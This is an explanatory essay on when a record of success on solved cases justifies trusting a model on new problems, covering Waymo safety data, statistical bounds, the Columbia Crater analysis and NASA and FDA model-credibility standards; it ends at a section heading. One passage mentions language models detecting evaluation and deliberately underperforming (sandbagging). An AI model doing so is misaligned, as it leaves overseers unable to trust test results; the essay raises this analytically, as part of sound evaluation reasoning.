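# When Success on Solved Cases Justifies Trusting AI Advice on New Problems

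## What success on solved cases can show about new ones

People usually test a model or an adviser before relying on it, using known-answer cases, which are problems whose answers they already have. Engineers compare a simulation with a laboratory experiment, weather services rerun old forecasts, and AI developers score their systems on exam questions with an answer key. The testers ultimately want help with a novel problem, one that nobody has solved and that differs from the tested cases in some way that may matter. A good score on known-answer cases is sometimes a strong reason to trust the answer to a novel problem and sometimes no reason at all, and the testers can't tell which from the score alone.

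Driverless cars are a simple example because every past mile is a case with a known outcome. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo's safety data page, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77). On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

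The 82% and the closure do not contradict each other. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways because the company had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. It had begun offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it does not include a car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone. A handful of freeway incidents gave the regulator better evidence about this hazard than 271 million miles of driving did. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department as saying that similar incidents on May 18 had already led to restrictions and corrective actions.

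Even on city streets, Waymo's record does not provide a single figure that would apply to a new city. Its rate of injury crashes varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate varies a lot, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo's rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), ranked the cities differently, with Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and only 35% below in San Francisco. Both sets of results may be right, since the first covers injury crashes and the second covers crashes in general.

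### Verification, validation and their limits

Engineers who build simulations use verification to check whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation to check whether its outputs match measurements of the real system. A simulation of air flowing over a wing can pass verification and still fail validation if its equations leave out something that real air does. Engineers call this model-form error, to distinguish it from error in the inputs.

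Engineers can validate a model only at particular points, such as one wing at one speed in one wind tunnel. NAFEMS, an association for engineers who use simulation, defines the validation domain as the region these points span. When analysts run the model at a new point inside this region, they assume that the error there resembles the error at neighbouring points. Outside it they are extrapolating, and the standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers require them to allow for extra uncertainty or run new experiments before anyone trusts the results.

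Machine-learning researchers use the related term "distribution shift" for any difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. The term covers more than extrapolation. Suppose a diagnostic program does well on young patients and badly on old ones, and a hospital tests it on a mostly young group. If a nursing home then adopts the program, its average error will rise even if every patient there falls inside the validation domain.

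### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system gets all of n known-answer cases right. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent draws from one population, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n, and the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 cases and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, because if the true rate were any higher, 300 cases in a row without an error would occur less than one time in twenty.

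Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods, adds that the rule also works for subgroups. A subgroup has fewer patients, so its bound is weaker. If 30 of the 300 patients in a trial were over 75, the bound is about 1% for all patients but about 10% for those over 75.

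Choosing the best of several candidates by their test results also weakens the evidence. One system, tested once, must handle 59 cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 5%. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that may decline to answer, chooses among many candidate rules on the same data, so it divides its 5% allowance for a false guarantee across 315 tests. That raises the requirement from 59 error-free cases to 171. A developer who tries dozens of versions of a model on one set of questions and reports the best has the same problem, whether or not the report mentions the other versions.

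The rarer a failure is, the more cases it takes to show that a system avoids it reliably. According to RAND, an American research institute, 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, over a yearly total of nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com, reports RAND's finding that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of that even without a death, and the company publishes no separate result for deaths because it has too few miles.

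Some safety engineers find this way of counting too pessimistic. A contributor to a system safety mailing list, in a post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that cars are always built with many precautions, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. The objection is fair, since a clean record is rarely the only evidence. But the contributor also defends the simple calculation as a check on optimism. It assumes the best possible conditions, in which nothing changes and every past mile is relevant, so a claim that fails even under those conditions is doubtful.

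What happens when those conditions do not hold? Suppose a share w of the new problems comes from outside the tested population. The record is silent about them, so in the worst case the system gets every one wrong, and the bound on the overall error rate becomes

w + (1 − w) × 3/n.

With 300 clean cases and w at 10%, that is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 10.9%. More testing of the same kind barely helps:

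| Clean cases | Bound if w = 0 | Bound if w = 1% | Bound if w = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.99% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 10.09% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10.01% |

With a hundred times as many cases, the last column falls from 10.9% to 10.01%. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a more general version of the same limit. It measures the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the old population and its probability in the new one. A shift of size ρ weakens the guarantee by at most ρ.

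But testers seldom know w. Software can be an exception. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe a small safety monitor that an automated solver proves safe on all inputs below 50. Inputs of 50 or more make up 0.57% of what it receives, so its failure rate can't exceed about 0.6%, even if nobody has tested any of them. To get a tighter bound, they sample from those inputs, where each test is worth 176 tests drawn at random from all inputs. This works only because they know how often each input occurs.

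Something close to the worst case can also happen in practice. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a system that warns of unsafe robot movements and aims to miss no more than about 5% of them. When the data contained no runs that began in the upper half of the room, the miss rate rose as such runs became more common in use, nearly as fast as the theoretical limit allows. When those runs made up a quarter or a half of the data, the miss rate stayed near 5% even after the mix changed. Including every important kind of case in the tests seems to matter more than matching the real proportions.

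### Two assumptions behind every such inference

Anyone who expects an AI system to succeed on a new problem because it succeeded on solved ones assumes that the new problem resembles the solved ones in the ways that matter, and that the system behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

The assumption of resemblance is that new cases are like solved ones in what matters. If 300 parachutes open, that record applies to a parachute in a different colour, but it may not apply to one from a new supplier, even in the same colour. Counting successes cannot show which differences are important; that takes some knowledge of how parachutes fail. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) specify how much a tester has to know. Their method tells a developer when to stop testing an AI agent, and it allows the test tasks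 to differ from real ones. But the developer must know how much more common each task is in use than in testing, and that ratio must have an upper limit. It has no limit if a task occurs in use but never in testing. They also write that the problem would be "hopeless" if the failure rate could change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, because past draws would carry no information about future ones.

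A steel beam meets the assumption of constant behaviour because it cannot detect whether it is being tested. Other systems can break the assumption by changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that an earlier version drove. Language models can also break it because some can detect when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and a model may deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). In the arithmetic above, a system that behaves differently under test puts every real case outside the tested population, so w and the bound are both 100%.

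### Four kinds of novelty

"New" covers several situations, and a clean record is worth something different in each.

The mildest kind of new problem is another instance of a familiar one, such as the next patient or the next left turn on an ordinary street. Here the 3/n rule applies without adjustment. But familiar populations can still produce new kinds of failure. Li and colleagues sorted the failures in a set of 5,001 sessions with coding agents into 538 categories. Even with no shift in the population, their basic procedure had to examine 3,045 sessions on average before it could certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure.

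A problem may instead involve a more extreme value of something the testers did vary, such as a higher speed or a heavier load. Engineers call this extrapolation. In 2003, engineers used a model called Crater to judge the damage to the Space Shuttle Columbia from a piece of foam far larger than any in the model's test data. Extrapolation can work if the same causes operate in the same way beyond the tested range, but test results from inside the range are weak evidence that they do.

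The outcome of a new problem can depend on a mechanism that played no part in the tested cases. For instance, when smooth airflow turns turbulent, equations that were accurate for smooth flow no longer describe the air's motion. A new mechanism is harder to catch than an extreme value. An engineer can compare a speed with the range of tested speeds, but every input may look ordinary when the missing cause isn't among them.

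Finally, some problems have answers that nobody can check even afterwards. A government that follows an adviser's economic plan sees how that plan turned out, but never how the rejected one would have. Such a problem may be close to the tested cases or far from them, but either way it lacks feedback. Regulators learned of Waymo's trouble with closures because cars visibly drove into them, and the company then had something to correct. If a wrong answer looks just like a right one, the record never gets worse, and people may keep trusting it indefinitely.

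### Hume, Goodman and the models of natural systems

Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of induction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past observations can prove that the next one will be like them. Such a proof would have to assume that nature is uniform, and the only support for that assumption is that nature has been uniform so far, which makes the argument circular. Statistics does not avoid the problem, because the 3/n rule assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, which is a technical version of the same assumption.

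In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore fits two predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, and the evidence alone can't settle which is right. Similarly, a record of correct answers on solved cases fits both "answers correctly" and "answers correctly when the testers know the answer", but only the first description predicts correct answers on the unsolved problems people want advice about. Most people will find the first description more natural, as they find green more natural than grue. A good deal of physics supports that preference when the answers come from a bridge model, but it needs an argument when they come from an adviser that can tell which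 answers people are able to check.

In a 1994 paper in *Science* on numerical models in the earth sciences, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant establish as true, a much stronger demand than the engineers' check on equations. Natural systems are open; groundwater, for example, flows through rock that no one has fully measured. Different models can also produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel, so a match with observation does not show that the model produced it for the right reasons. A match does confirm the model, but only partially and by degrees. On their account, confirmation grows with both the number and the diversity of matching observations. The robot experiment fits that well, since data from both halves of the room kept the warning system reliable, while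 extra data from the lower half alone would not have improved its warnings in the upper half.

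## The Columbia foam strike and the NASA standard that followed

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the Space Shuttle Columbia and struck the left wing. Engineers had two weeks to work out whether the shuttle could return safely. Nobody had tested its heat shield against a piece of foam that large, so the engineers used models with a track record on much smaller debris and concluded that the crew was in no danger. On February 1, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air entered the wing through a breach in its leading edge. The shuttle broke up and all seven astronauts died.

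The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) contains the equation the engineers used, the debris sizes used to test it, and a transcript of what the managers heard. Readers can use these to trace how a record on tested cases led to confidence about an untested one.

### What Crater had a record on

Two materials protected the wing from the heat of re-entry. Tiles covered the underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a brittle composite, formed the leading edge. To estimate damage to the tiles, engineers at Boeing, one of NASA's contractors, used a program called Crater. Its equation goes back to 1966, when Apollo engineers wanted to estimate the damage from micrometeoroids. Others adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. Its usual purpose was to check, on launch day, whether small pieces of ice falling off the tank could threaten the shuttle. The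 equation gives p, the depth to which a piece of debris penetrates a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, and ρ_P is its density. V is the part of the debris's velocity at right angles to the surface, and V* is the velocity needed to break through the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from test results rather than from physical theory.

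The angle of impact matters a great deal because only the perpendicular part of the velocity counts. The engineers estimated the foam was travelling at about 750 feet per second. Its perpendicular velocity would have been about 65 feet per second if it struck at 5 degrees and about 257 feet per second at 20 degrees.

Engineers had compared Crater with ice-drop tests in 1978 and with foam tests in 1979 and 1999. No projectile was larger than 3 cubic inches, and the targets were single tiles, although tiles on the shuttle sit side by side in groups. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed that larger pieces could hit the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board set the tested ranges beside the values in the Columbia analysis (LI-900 and LI-2200 are two types of tile):

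| Quantity | Tested or validated range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches |
| Cylinder | up to 3/8 inch across and 3 inches long | 6 inches across and 20 inches long |
| Block | up to 3 × 1 × 1 inches | 20 × 10 × 6 inches |
| Diameter (d) | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length ÷ diameter (L/d) | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density of the foam | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
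| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |
| Tile | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 |

An engineer who checked the equation's inputs one at a time would have found most of them in order. Speed, density and the ratio of length to diameter were all inside their ranges, and only the diameter was outside, at three times the maximum. But the ratio says nothing about size, since a splinter and a block as big as a picnic cooler can have the same proportions. Volume, which is not an input at all, was 400 times the largest value in the tests. (The engineers themselves thought it was 640 times, because one of their early estimates was a block of 20 × 16 × 6 inches.)

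How much work was the equation doing over that distance? The terms for size combine to L^0.45 × d^0.55. Going from the 3/8 by 3 inch cylinder to the 6 by 20 inch one multiplies the length by 6.67 and the diameter by 16, so, all else equal, the predicted depth grows by a factor of

6.67^0.45 × 16^0.55 ≈ 2.35 × 4.59 ≈ 10.8.

Over the same step, the volume grows about 1,700-fold, but Crater predicts that the depth grows only about 11-fold. That prediction depends on two exponents that nobody had checked at this scale. Suppose the true exponent for diameter were 0.65 instead of 0.55. Across the validated range of diameters, from 0.4 to 2 inches, the error would change the depth by at most 17%, which could easily pass for scatter in the tests. Over the step to 6 inches, the depth would grow about 14-fold instead of 11-fold.

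The Board found that, within its validated limits, the Crater tool predicts more damage than occurs, but that its precision outside those limits is unknown.

### The result that engineers discounted

Boeing's engineers ran the analysis over the weekend of January 18. The person who ran Crater was formally trained in it but had used it only twice before, and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and nobody consulted the more experienced analysts in California.

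The Crater equation predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. If this was right, hot gas could reach the aluminium airframe during re-entry. The engineers assessing the debris discounted the result, partly because Crater had overpredicted damage in tests with small projectiles. They also pointed out that the equation leaves out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the material above it.

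The team's central error was relying on the small-projectile tests. Those tests showed that Crater overestimates damage, but only for debris of up to 3 cubic inches. Nobody had measured whether it predicts too much or too little at 1,200 cubic inches. Running the equation at that size was already an extrapolation, and the team extrapolated again by assuming that the equation's bias would stay the same. Engineers called Crater "conservative," which probably made the second extrapolation harder to notice, because the word seems to describe the program in general rather than its results in particular tests. If the team thought Crater was unreliable at this size, it should have concluded that it did not know how deep the damage went.

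The argument about the dense layer was better because it relied on a physical mechanism, and the layer is there whatever hits the tile. But the engineers had no calculation of how large a piece of foam the layer would stop. They assumed that it held and used that assumption in their next model. For the area around the landing gear door, they calculated the heating of a gouge about 7 inches wide and 30 inches long that stopped at the dense layer. The calculation predicted no burn-through, but it could hardly have addressed the case Crater had predicted, in which the foam went all the way through the tile.

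The team may have been right about the tiles. After the accident, investigators fired foam at a tiled landing gear door and saw insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. Foam that hit the door on Columbia would have struck at about 5 degrees. The damage threshold also agreed with the 1999 tests, so in that respect the results from much smaller projectiles applied to the larger foam. If the foam had hit only tiles, Columbia might well have landed safely, and the analysis would have looked like another success for Crater.

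### From ice to foam

The foam hit the leading edge, where Crater did not apply. For the carbon panels there, the engineers used a similar equation that others had fitted to ice impact tests in 1984. Those tests used ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long to help designers decide how thick the panels should be.

This equation indicated that debris would penetrate a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the debris's path produced twelve possible impacts on tile and one on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. So the only model available for the leading edge predicted that this impact would make a hole. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees, though they had no calculation for this either. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analysed the carbon panels any further.

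Foam is about 24 times less dense than ice, but the piece that struck Columbia was much larger than the ice cylinder used in the tests. The cylinder had a volume of only about 2.3 cubic inches and weighed roughly 0.075 pounds, while the Board later put the foam's weight at 1.67 pounds. The foam was therefore about 22 times heavier and, at equal speed, carried 22 times the energy. Foam also crushes and spreads its load over a wider area, so neither density nor weight alone is enough to predict the damage.

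To find out, the investigators used a gas gun at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas that had simulated bird strikes on aircraft. They first shot a foam block at panel 6 from the shuttle Discovery. This made a 5.5-inch crack in the panel, which would probably not have let in enough hot air to do serious harm. Then they shot a 1.67-pound block at panel 8 from Atlantis, at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25.1 degrees. The block made a hole of roughly 16 by 17 inches.

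The angle was about four degrees steeper than the one the team had considered during the flight, partly because the investigators added three degrees to allow for the foam's rotation. The test refutes the general belief that foam could not break these panels, which had kept engineers from looking harder, but it does not prove that foam at exactly 21 degrees would have made such a hole. The contrast between the two shots also shows that a test can come close to the real case and still mislead. The first shot hit panel 6, only two places along the wing from panel 8, but the neighbouring panels were fibreglass copies and the block hit at a different orientation. If the investigators had stopped there, they would have had a realistic full-scale test with a mostly reassuring result.

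The Board reports that NASA continued to rely heavily on Crater even after the accident, and that one of the agency's working groups wanted to use the new tests to validate it. This was one reason the Board took a direct part in designing the tests.

### What the managers had to go on

Managers also had the record of past flights, on some of which foam had come off the tank. After an earlier mission, STS-112, the official reason for continuing to fly was that 112 flights had passed without damage that threatened safety. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team for Columbia, wrote in an e-mail on January 21 that this rationale "was lousy then and still is". The arithmetic supports her, because even if all 112 flights were comparable, a clean record would leave a 95% upper bound of about 2.6% on the risk of loss per flight, or one loss in 38. The flights were not all comparable. Calvin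 Schomburg, a NASA tile specialist, recalled only "two or three times" when a piece this large had hit the shuttle, and with three clean cases the upper bound rises to 63%.

The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, which might have shown the damage directly and made most of the extrapolation unnecessary. On January 22 NASA cancelled a request for such pictures within 90 minutes of making it. Managers would reconsider only if the engineers could show a "mandatory" need, which they could not do without the pictures. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham also said that nothing could be done even if the pictures did show damage.

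At seven in the morning on January 24, the engineers presented their findings to Don McCormack, who managed the room that handled technical problems during the flight. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that they were using Crater on debris hundreds of times larger than anything in Boeing's database. An hour later McCormack summarised their work aloud for Ham's team, without their charts. He called Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about its inputs (the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle). He did not mention that the model had no record on debris of this size. That would have left its results in doubt even if everyone had known the inputs exactly. The managers asked no technical questions, and the official minutes do not mention the foam.

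### The standard

In 2004 a NASA review considered which of the Board's findings applied to the whole agency, and one of its recommendations led to a standard for models of every kind. The current edition, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), contains 43 requirements. A project must follow them only if its own directives adopt them, but NASA highly recommends them wherever a model supports a critical decision.

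The standard distinguishes a model's limits of operation, beyond which it does not work correctly, from its domain of validation, which is often much smaller. Between the two boundaries, the model still produces an answer, and that answer may look normal. Crater, for example, returned a depth for a 6-inch diameter just as it did for a 1-inch one.

Developers must record both boundaries and list the model's permissible uses. Before anyone applies the model to something new, a use assessment compares the proposed use with the permissible ones. Analysts who go outside the permissible uses or the domain of validation must attach a warning, which NASA calls a placard, to the results. It must state what kind of limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. They must also explicitly warn decision-makers of any violated assumption, violated limit or unfavourable use assessment,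 with at least a rough estimate of the effect of each.

A placard on the Crater results would have stated that the foam's diameter was three times the validated maximum, that its volume was 400 times the largest in the tests, and that the effect on the predicted depth was unknown. McCormack's summary contained no such warning.

NASA also asks for levels from 0 to 4 on eleven separate factors. Five of them concern how developers built and tested the model, and six concern the particular use and its results. The definitions for validation and for the use assessment bear most directly on Columbia:

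| Level | Validation | Use assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Results "compare favorably" with measurements on the real system "in its operating environment". Validation points "completely span" its domain of operation. All response quantities agree. | The use is within the domain of validation and "nearly identical" to previous uses. |
| 3 | Results compare favourably with measurements on the real system "in a representative environment". Validation points "significantly span" the domain of operation. All important response quantities agree. | The use is within the domain of verification, where the program solves its equations accurately, and differs "in minor ways" from prior uses. |
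| 2 | Results compare favourably with measurements from "a representative system". Validation points are "within" the domain of operation. At least some important response quantities agree. | The use is within the model's limits and differs "in moderate ways" from prior uses. |
| 1 | "The model is conceptually validated": the problem is clear, and the design is correct and addresses it. | The type and purpose of the model fit, its assumptions are acceptable, and it can produce the desired outputs. The use "departs substantially" from prior uses or is the first. |
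| 0 | "Insufficient evidence" | "Insufficient evidence" |

A model can also reach validation levels 2 to 4 if its results agree with those of a more detailed model that meets the conditions for the same level.

Applying these definitions to Crater shows why NASA needs both columns. Level 2 for validation requires the tests to fall somewhere within the range of real conditions, but not to cover it. Crater could arguably have earned a 2 for its tests on small debris, and it would have kept that score when engineers applied it to a block 400 times larger. Its use assessment could have been 1 at most, because no one had used Crater during a flight before Columbia, and the debris was unlike any it had handled. Even a 1 requires that the model's omissions be acceptable for the new purpose, which is doubtful because Crater left out the layer that was supposed to stop the foam.

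The use assessment also has a weakness. Level 3 requires only that the use fall within the domain of verification, so an analyst can extrapolate beyond every measurement and still report a 3 out of 4 if the new use resembles earlier ones. In that case, the warning appears on the placard rather than in the score.

NASA sets no pass mark, so each project must choose its own thresholds and report where it falls short of them. NASA also advises against combining the factors, so excellent software testing cannot make up for missing validation. How strictly a project should apply the standard depends on what could go wrong and how much the decision relies on the model. In NASA's example matrix, all the requirements apply when people could die and the model has at least a moderate influence on the decision.

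The standard might not have saved Columbia. It would have addressed one clear failure, the loss of the engineers' main caveat between seven and eight o'clock. It might have done less about the leading edge, where the model's warning was right but engineers overrode it by judgement, because a standard for models has less influence on what people conclude after the model has run. A placard also does not oblige anyone to act, so managers who believed that nothing could be done about damage might have read it and carried on.

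### Working outside the domain, and AI models

In a handbook on applying the standard, NASA (2026) accepts that exploration and research will often take models outside their domain of validation. NASA builds one-of-a-kind systems and can seldom test them in the conditions they will meet, so a ban on extrapolation would leave its engineers without models when they most need them. NASA instead advises engineers to pay more attention to the underlying physics and to every source of error, and to extend the domain with further tests at every opportunity. If operational data later confirm a prediction made outside the domain, engineers may enlarge the domain to include it.

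A safe landing does not satisfy that last rule, because it does not show how the predicted depth of damage compares with the measured depth. Yet each time a shuttle landed safely after losing foam, managers became more inclined to treat foam strikes as familiar. A small amount of the required evidence did exist, and during Columbia's flight Boeing was comparing predicted and measured tile damage from an earlier mission, STS-87.

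The handbook describes a model of the International Space Station's power supply as an example of good validation. The model predicts how much current is lost when parts of the station shade its solar panels. It uses a simplified geometry of the station and largely neglects light reflected from nearby hardware. Engineers compared its predictions with video stills and electrical readings from the station in orbit and found good agreement. NASA rates this validation as Level 4 because the measurements came from the real system, in its real environment, across its whole range of operation. Within its tested range, a crude model validated this way deserves more trust than a sophisticated model that hasn't been.

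The handbook also covers AI models, and its guidance depends on what the model does. If a model predicts how a real system will respond, the standard should apply in most cases, much as it does to other statistical models. Developers must test the model on data independent of its training data. They should also check that the training data include abnormal conditions and are not "too clean", since real inputs are noisy. Tuning is a particular danger because it can make a machine-learned substitute for a slower simulation fit the validation data closely but fail on everything else. Developers should therefore hold some of the validation data back from tuning. Even a model that passes on the held-back data can fail under distribution shift, because those data usually come from the same conditions as the rest. With many commercial products, outsiders cannot examine the training data, which in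 NASA's view may make evaluation difficult or impossible.

According to the handbook, the standard "may have less applicability" to AI that does something other than predict a real system's response, such as chatbots, image generators and note-taking programs. For these, NASA recommends evaluation criteria from the AI field.

This is sensible for a chatbot that drafts a report. It is less clear what should happen when an engineer asks the same chatbot whether a block of foam will break a panel. The answer is a prediction about a real system, so the standard's questions ought to apply, but it is hard to see how anyone would answer them. Crater's diameter input has a validated range of 0.4 to 2 inches, so an analyst can see at once that 6 inches is outside it. A chatbot accepts any text, and its testers have no comparable scale for how far a new question is from the ones they tested.

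### Does the standard grade the wrong thing?

Barna Szabó, of the simulation software company Engineering Software Research and Development, argues that standards like NASA's omit what decision-makers need to know. He makes the same criticism of standards from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, including V&V 40, which covers models of medical devices and borrows several of NASA's concepts. In his view, these standards establish credibility, meaning evidence that people carried out the appropriate checks, but not reliability, meaning how accurately a model predicts the quantity that the decision depends on. A model can fully comply without any estimate of its error. The 0 to 4 levels are rankings, so a spacecraft designer cannot tell from a 3 for validation whether the safety margins are correct to within 3%.

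His alternative starts from what he calls the domain of calibration, which is the restrictions that follow from a model's assumptions and the range of the data used to fit its parameters. He considers predictions reliable only if the model is properly formulated and the inputs lie inside that domain. He also wants analysts to estimate numerical error by solving the same problem at increasing resolution and watching the answer converge. By his criteria, the large majority of model development projects, past and present, are "improper".

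Szabó has a commercial interest here, since he also urges organisations to make software suppliers show they meet technical criteria of the kind he favours, and he writes that older competing programs "were not designed with reliability in mind". That is a reason to read him carefully, but it doesn't make him wrong. One of NASA's requirements supports his point. Analysts must report the uncertainty in their results to decision-makers, but they can comply by stating clearly that no estimate is available.

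He does overstate how far the standard is about process, because it also sets requirements for outcomes. To reach Level 2 or above for validation, a model must agree with measurements or with a better-validated model. For NASA, a favourable comparison requires at least that the uncertainty ranges of the two overlap. Projects must also record in advance how close the agreement has to be, although the final grade does not show the numbers.

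The best reply to Szabó, though, is that an error estimate is hardest to get where decision-makers most want one. He is right to insist on one inside the tested range, where a project that reports only levels is withholding something it could measure. Outside that range, there are no measurements from which to calculate the error, and his own rule gives no number either. Applied to Columbia, his rule would have classed Crater's prediction as unreliable because the diameter lay outside the domain of calibration. NASA's use assessment would have produced the same warning.

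One of Szabó's own examples shows the difficulty. A helicopter is damaged in a war zone, and the commanding officer must decide whether to destroy it or have someone fly it 250 miles to a repair base. He writes that the officer needs to know the probability of catastrophic failure. If engineers have tested similar damage on similar aircraft, they may be able to supply a meaningful probability. If they haven't, they can still get a number from a model, but the officer would be better served by hearing that no tests support it.

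## Medical device models and the test of applicability

Makers of medical devices often have to test a computational model against bench or animal experiments and then use it for decisions about patients. Engineers can film a stent opening inside a silicone tube, but they can't give healthy people strokes to check a simulation of clot removal. In *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (2017), Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Sandia National Laboratories attribute this to ethical, technological and financial obstacles. They argue that evaluators must therefore assess applicability, meaning how relevant a model and its validation evidence are to the intended use. Evaluators using their method list the differences between the validation tests and the intended use and look for evidence on each, whereas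 NASA's use assessment gives a score.

### How much evidence a model needs

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much evidence a medical device model needs. A team that follows it tries to show that a model is credible for a specific use, not in general. The team first writes down the question of interest, which is the decision or concern at stake, and then defines the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering that question alongside any other evidence.

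The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) borrows these ideas from V&V 40 and illustrates them with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants from their baseline characteristics and lab results, and to send them home based on the model's prediction alone. Drug B comes in multidose vials. An AI camera system checks the fill level of every vial, and the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release.

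The next step is to assess model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. A wrong decision about either drug could cause serious harm, so the consequence is high for both. The model for Drug A also has high influence because nothing else informs the decision, so its model risk is high. For Drug B, the sample measurements also inform the decision, so the camera system has low influence and its model risk is medium. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one use and low-risk in another.

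A manufacturer can also lower the risk by relying on other evidence instead of improving the model, which is reasonable as long as that evidence would catch the same errors. Suppose the manufacturer of Drug B measures 30 vials per batch and finds them all correct. By the 3/n rule, up to about 10% of the batch could still be wrong. The sample would reveal a pump that underfills every vial, but if only one vial in a thousand is underfilled, the camera is almost the only safeguard. The model's influence is therefore high for faults that rare, regardless of how the assessment rates it.

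Model risk determines how demanding the team's credibility goals should be. The team sets a goal for each factor, such as the quality of the code, the form of the equations, the samples and conditions in the validation tests, and applicability. NASA's levels have the same definitions for every project, but a V&V 40 team can write its own scale for each factor. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* contains an example scale for the range of patients in a validation dataset. At the lowest grade, the patients represent a very narrow part of the intended population, such as average patients, and at the highest they represent all of it. A team with a high-risk model would normally aim for the highest grade.

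Finally, the team gathers the evidence and judges whether it is adequate for the context of use. An outsider needs to see the reasoning as well as the grades, because the team may have written the scale, chosen the goal and graded its own work.

### Listing the differences

A bench test can differ from a patient in its conditions, such as the stiffness of a blood vessel, and in what it measures. *In silico trials*, a review of models used in the regulation of medical products, explains that the quantity that matters for the decision may be too deep in the body to measure. Engineers might measure how far a stent opens when they need to know the stress inside the artery wall. A model could accurately predict how far the stent opens but be wrong about the stress.

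Pathmanathan and colleagues use a twelve-step method to break the broad question of applicability into narrow ones that experts can answer with evidence. The analyst first states the model's purpose, describes the real setting and the model that will be used there, and collects the available validation evidence. The analyst then picks the most relevant test as the primary evidence and describes both the physical test and the model of it. This gives four descriptions to compare: the real test, the model of the test, the real patients and the model of the patients.

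The analyst then lists what the two models share, how they differ, and how the real test differs from the real patients. Each changed part of the model has to be justified, and so do the unchanged parts, because an assumption that was harmless in the test may be wrong in a patient. Engineers applied the same Crater equation to the Columbia foam as to small debris, so a list of changes to the model would have been empty.

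The analyst also checks whether the test measured the quantity that matters and whether the model as a whole leaves out something important about patients. The method ends with an overall judgement that is explicitly subjective.

### Removing a clot from a brain artery

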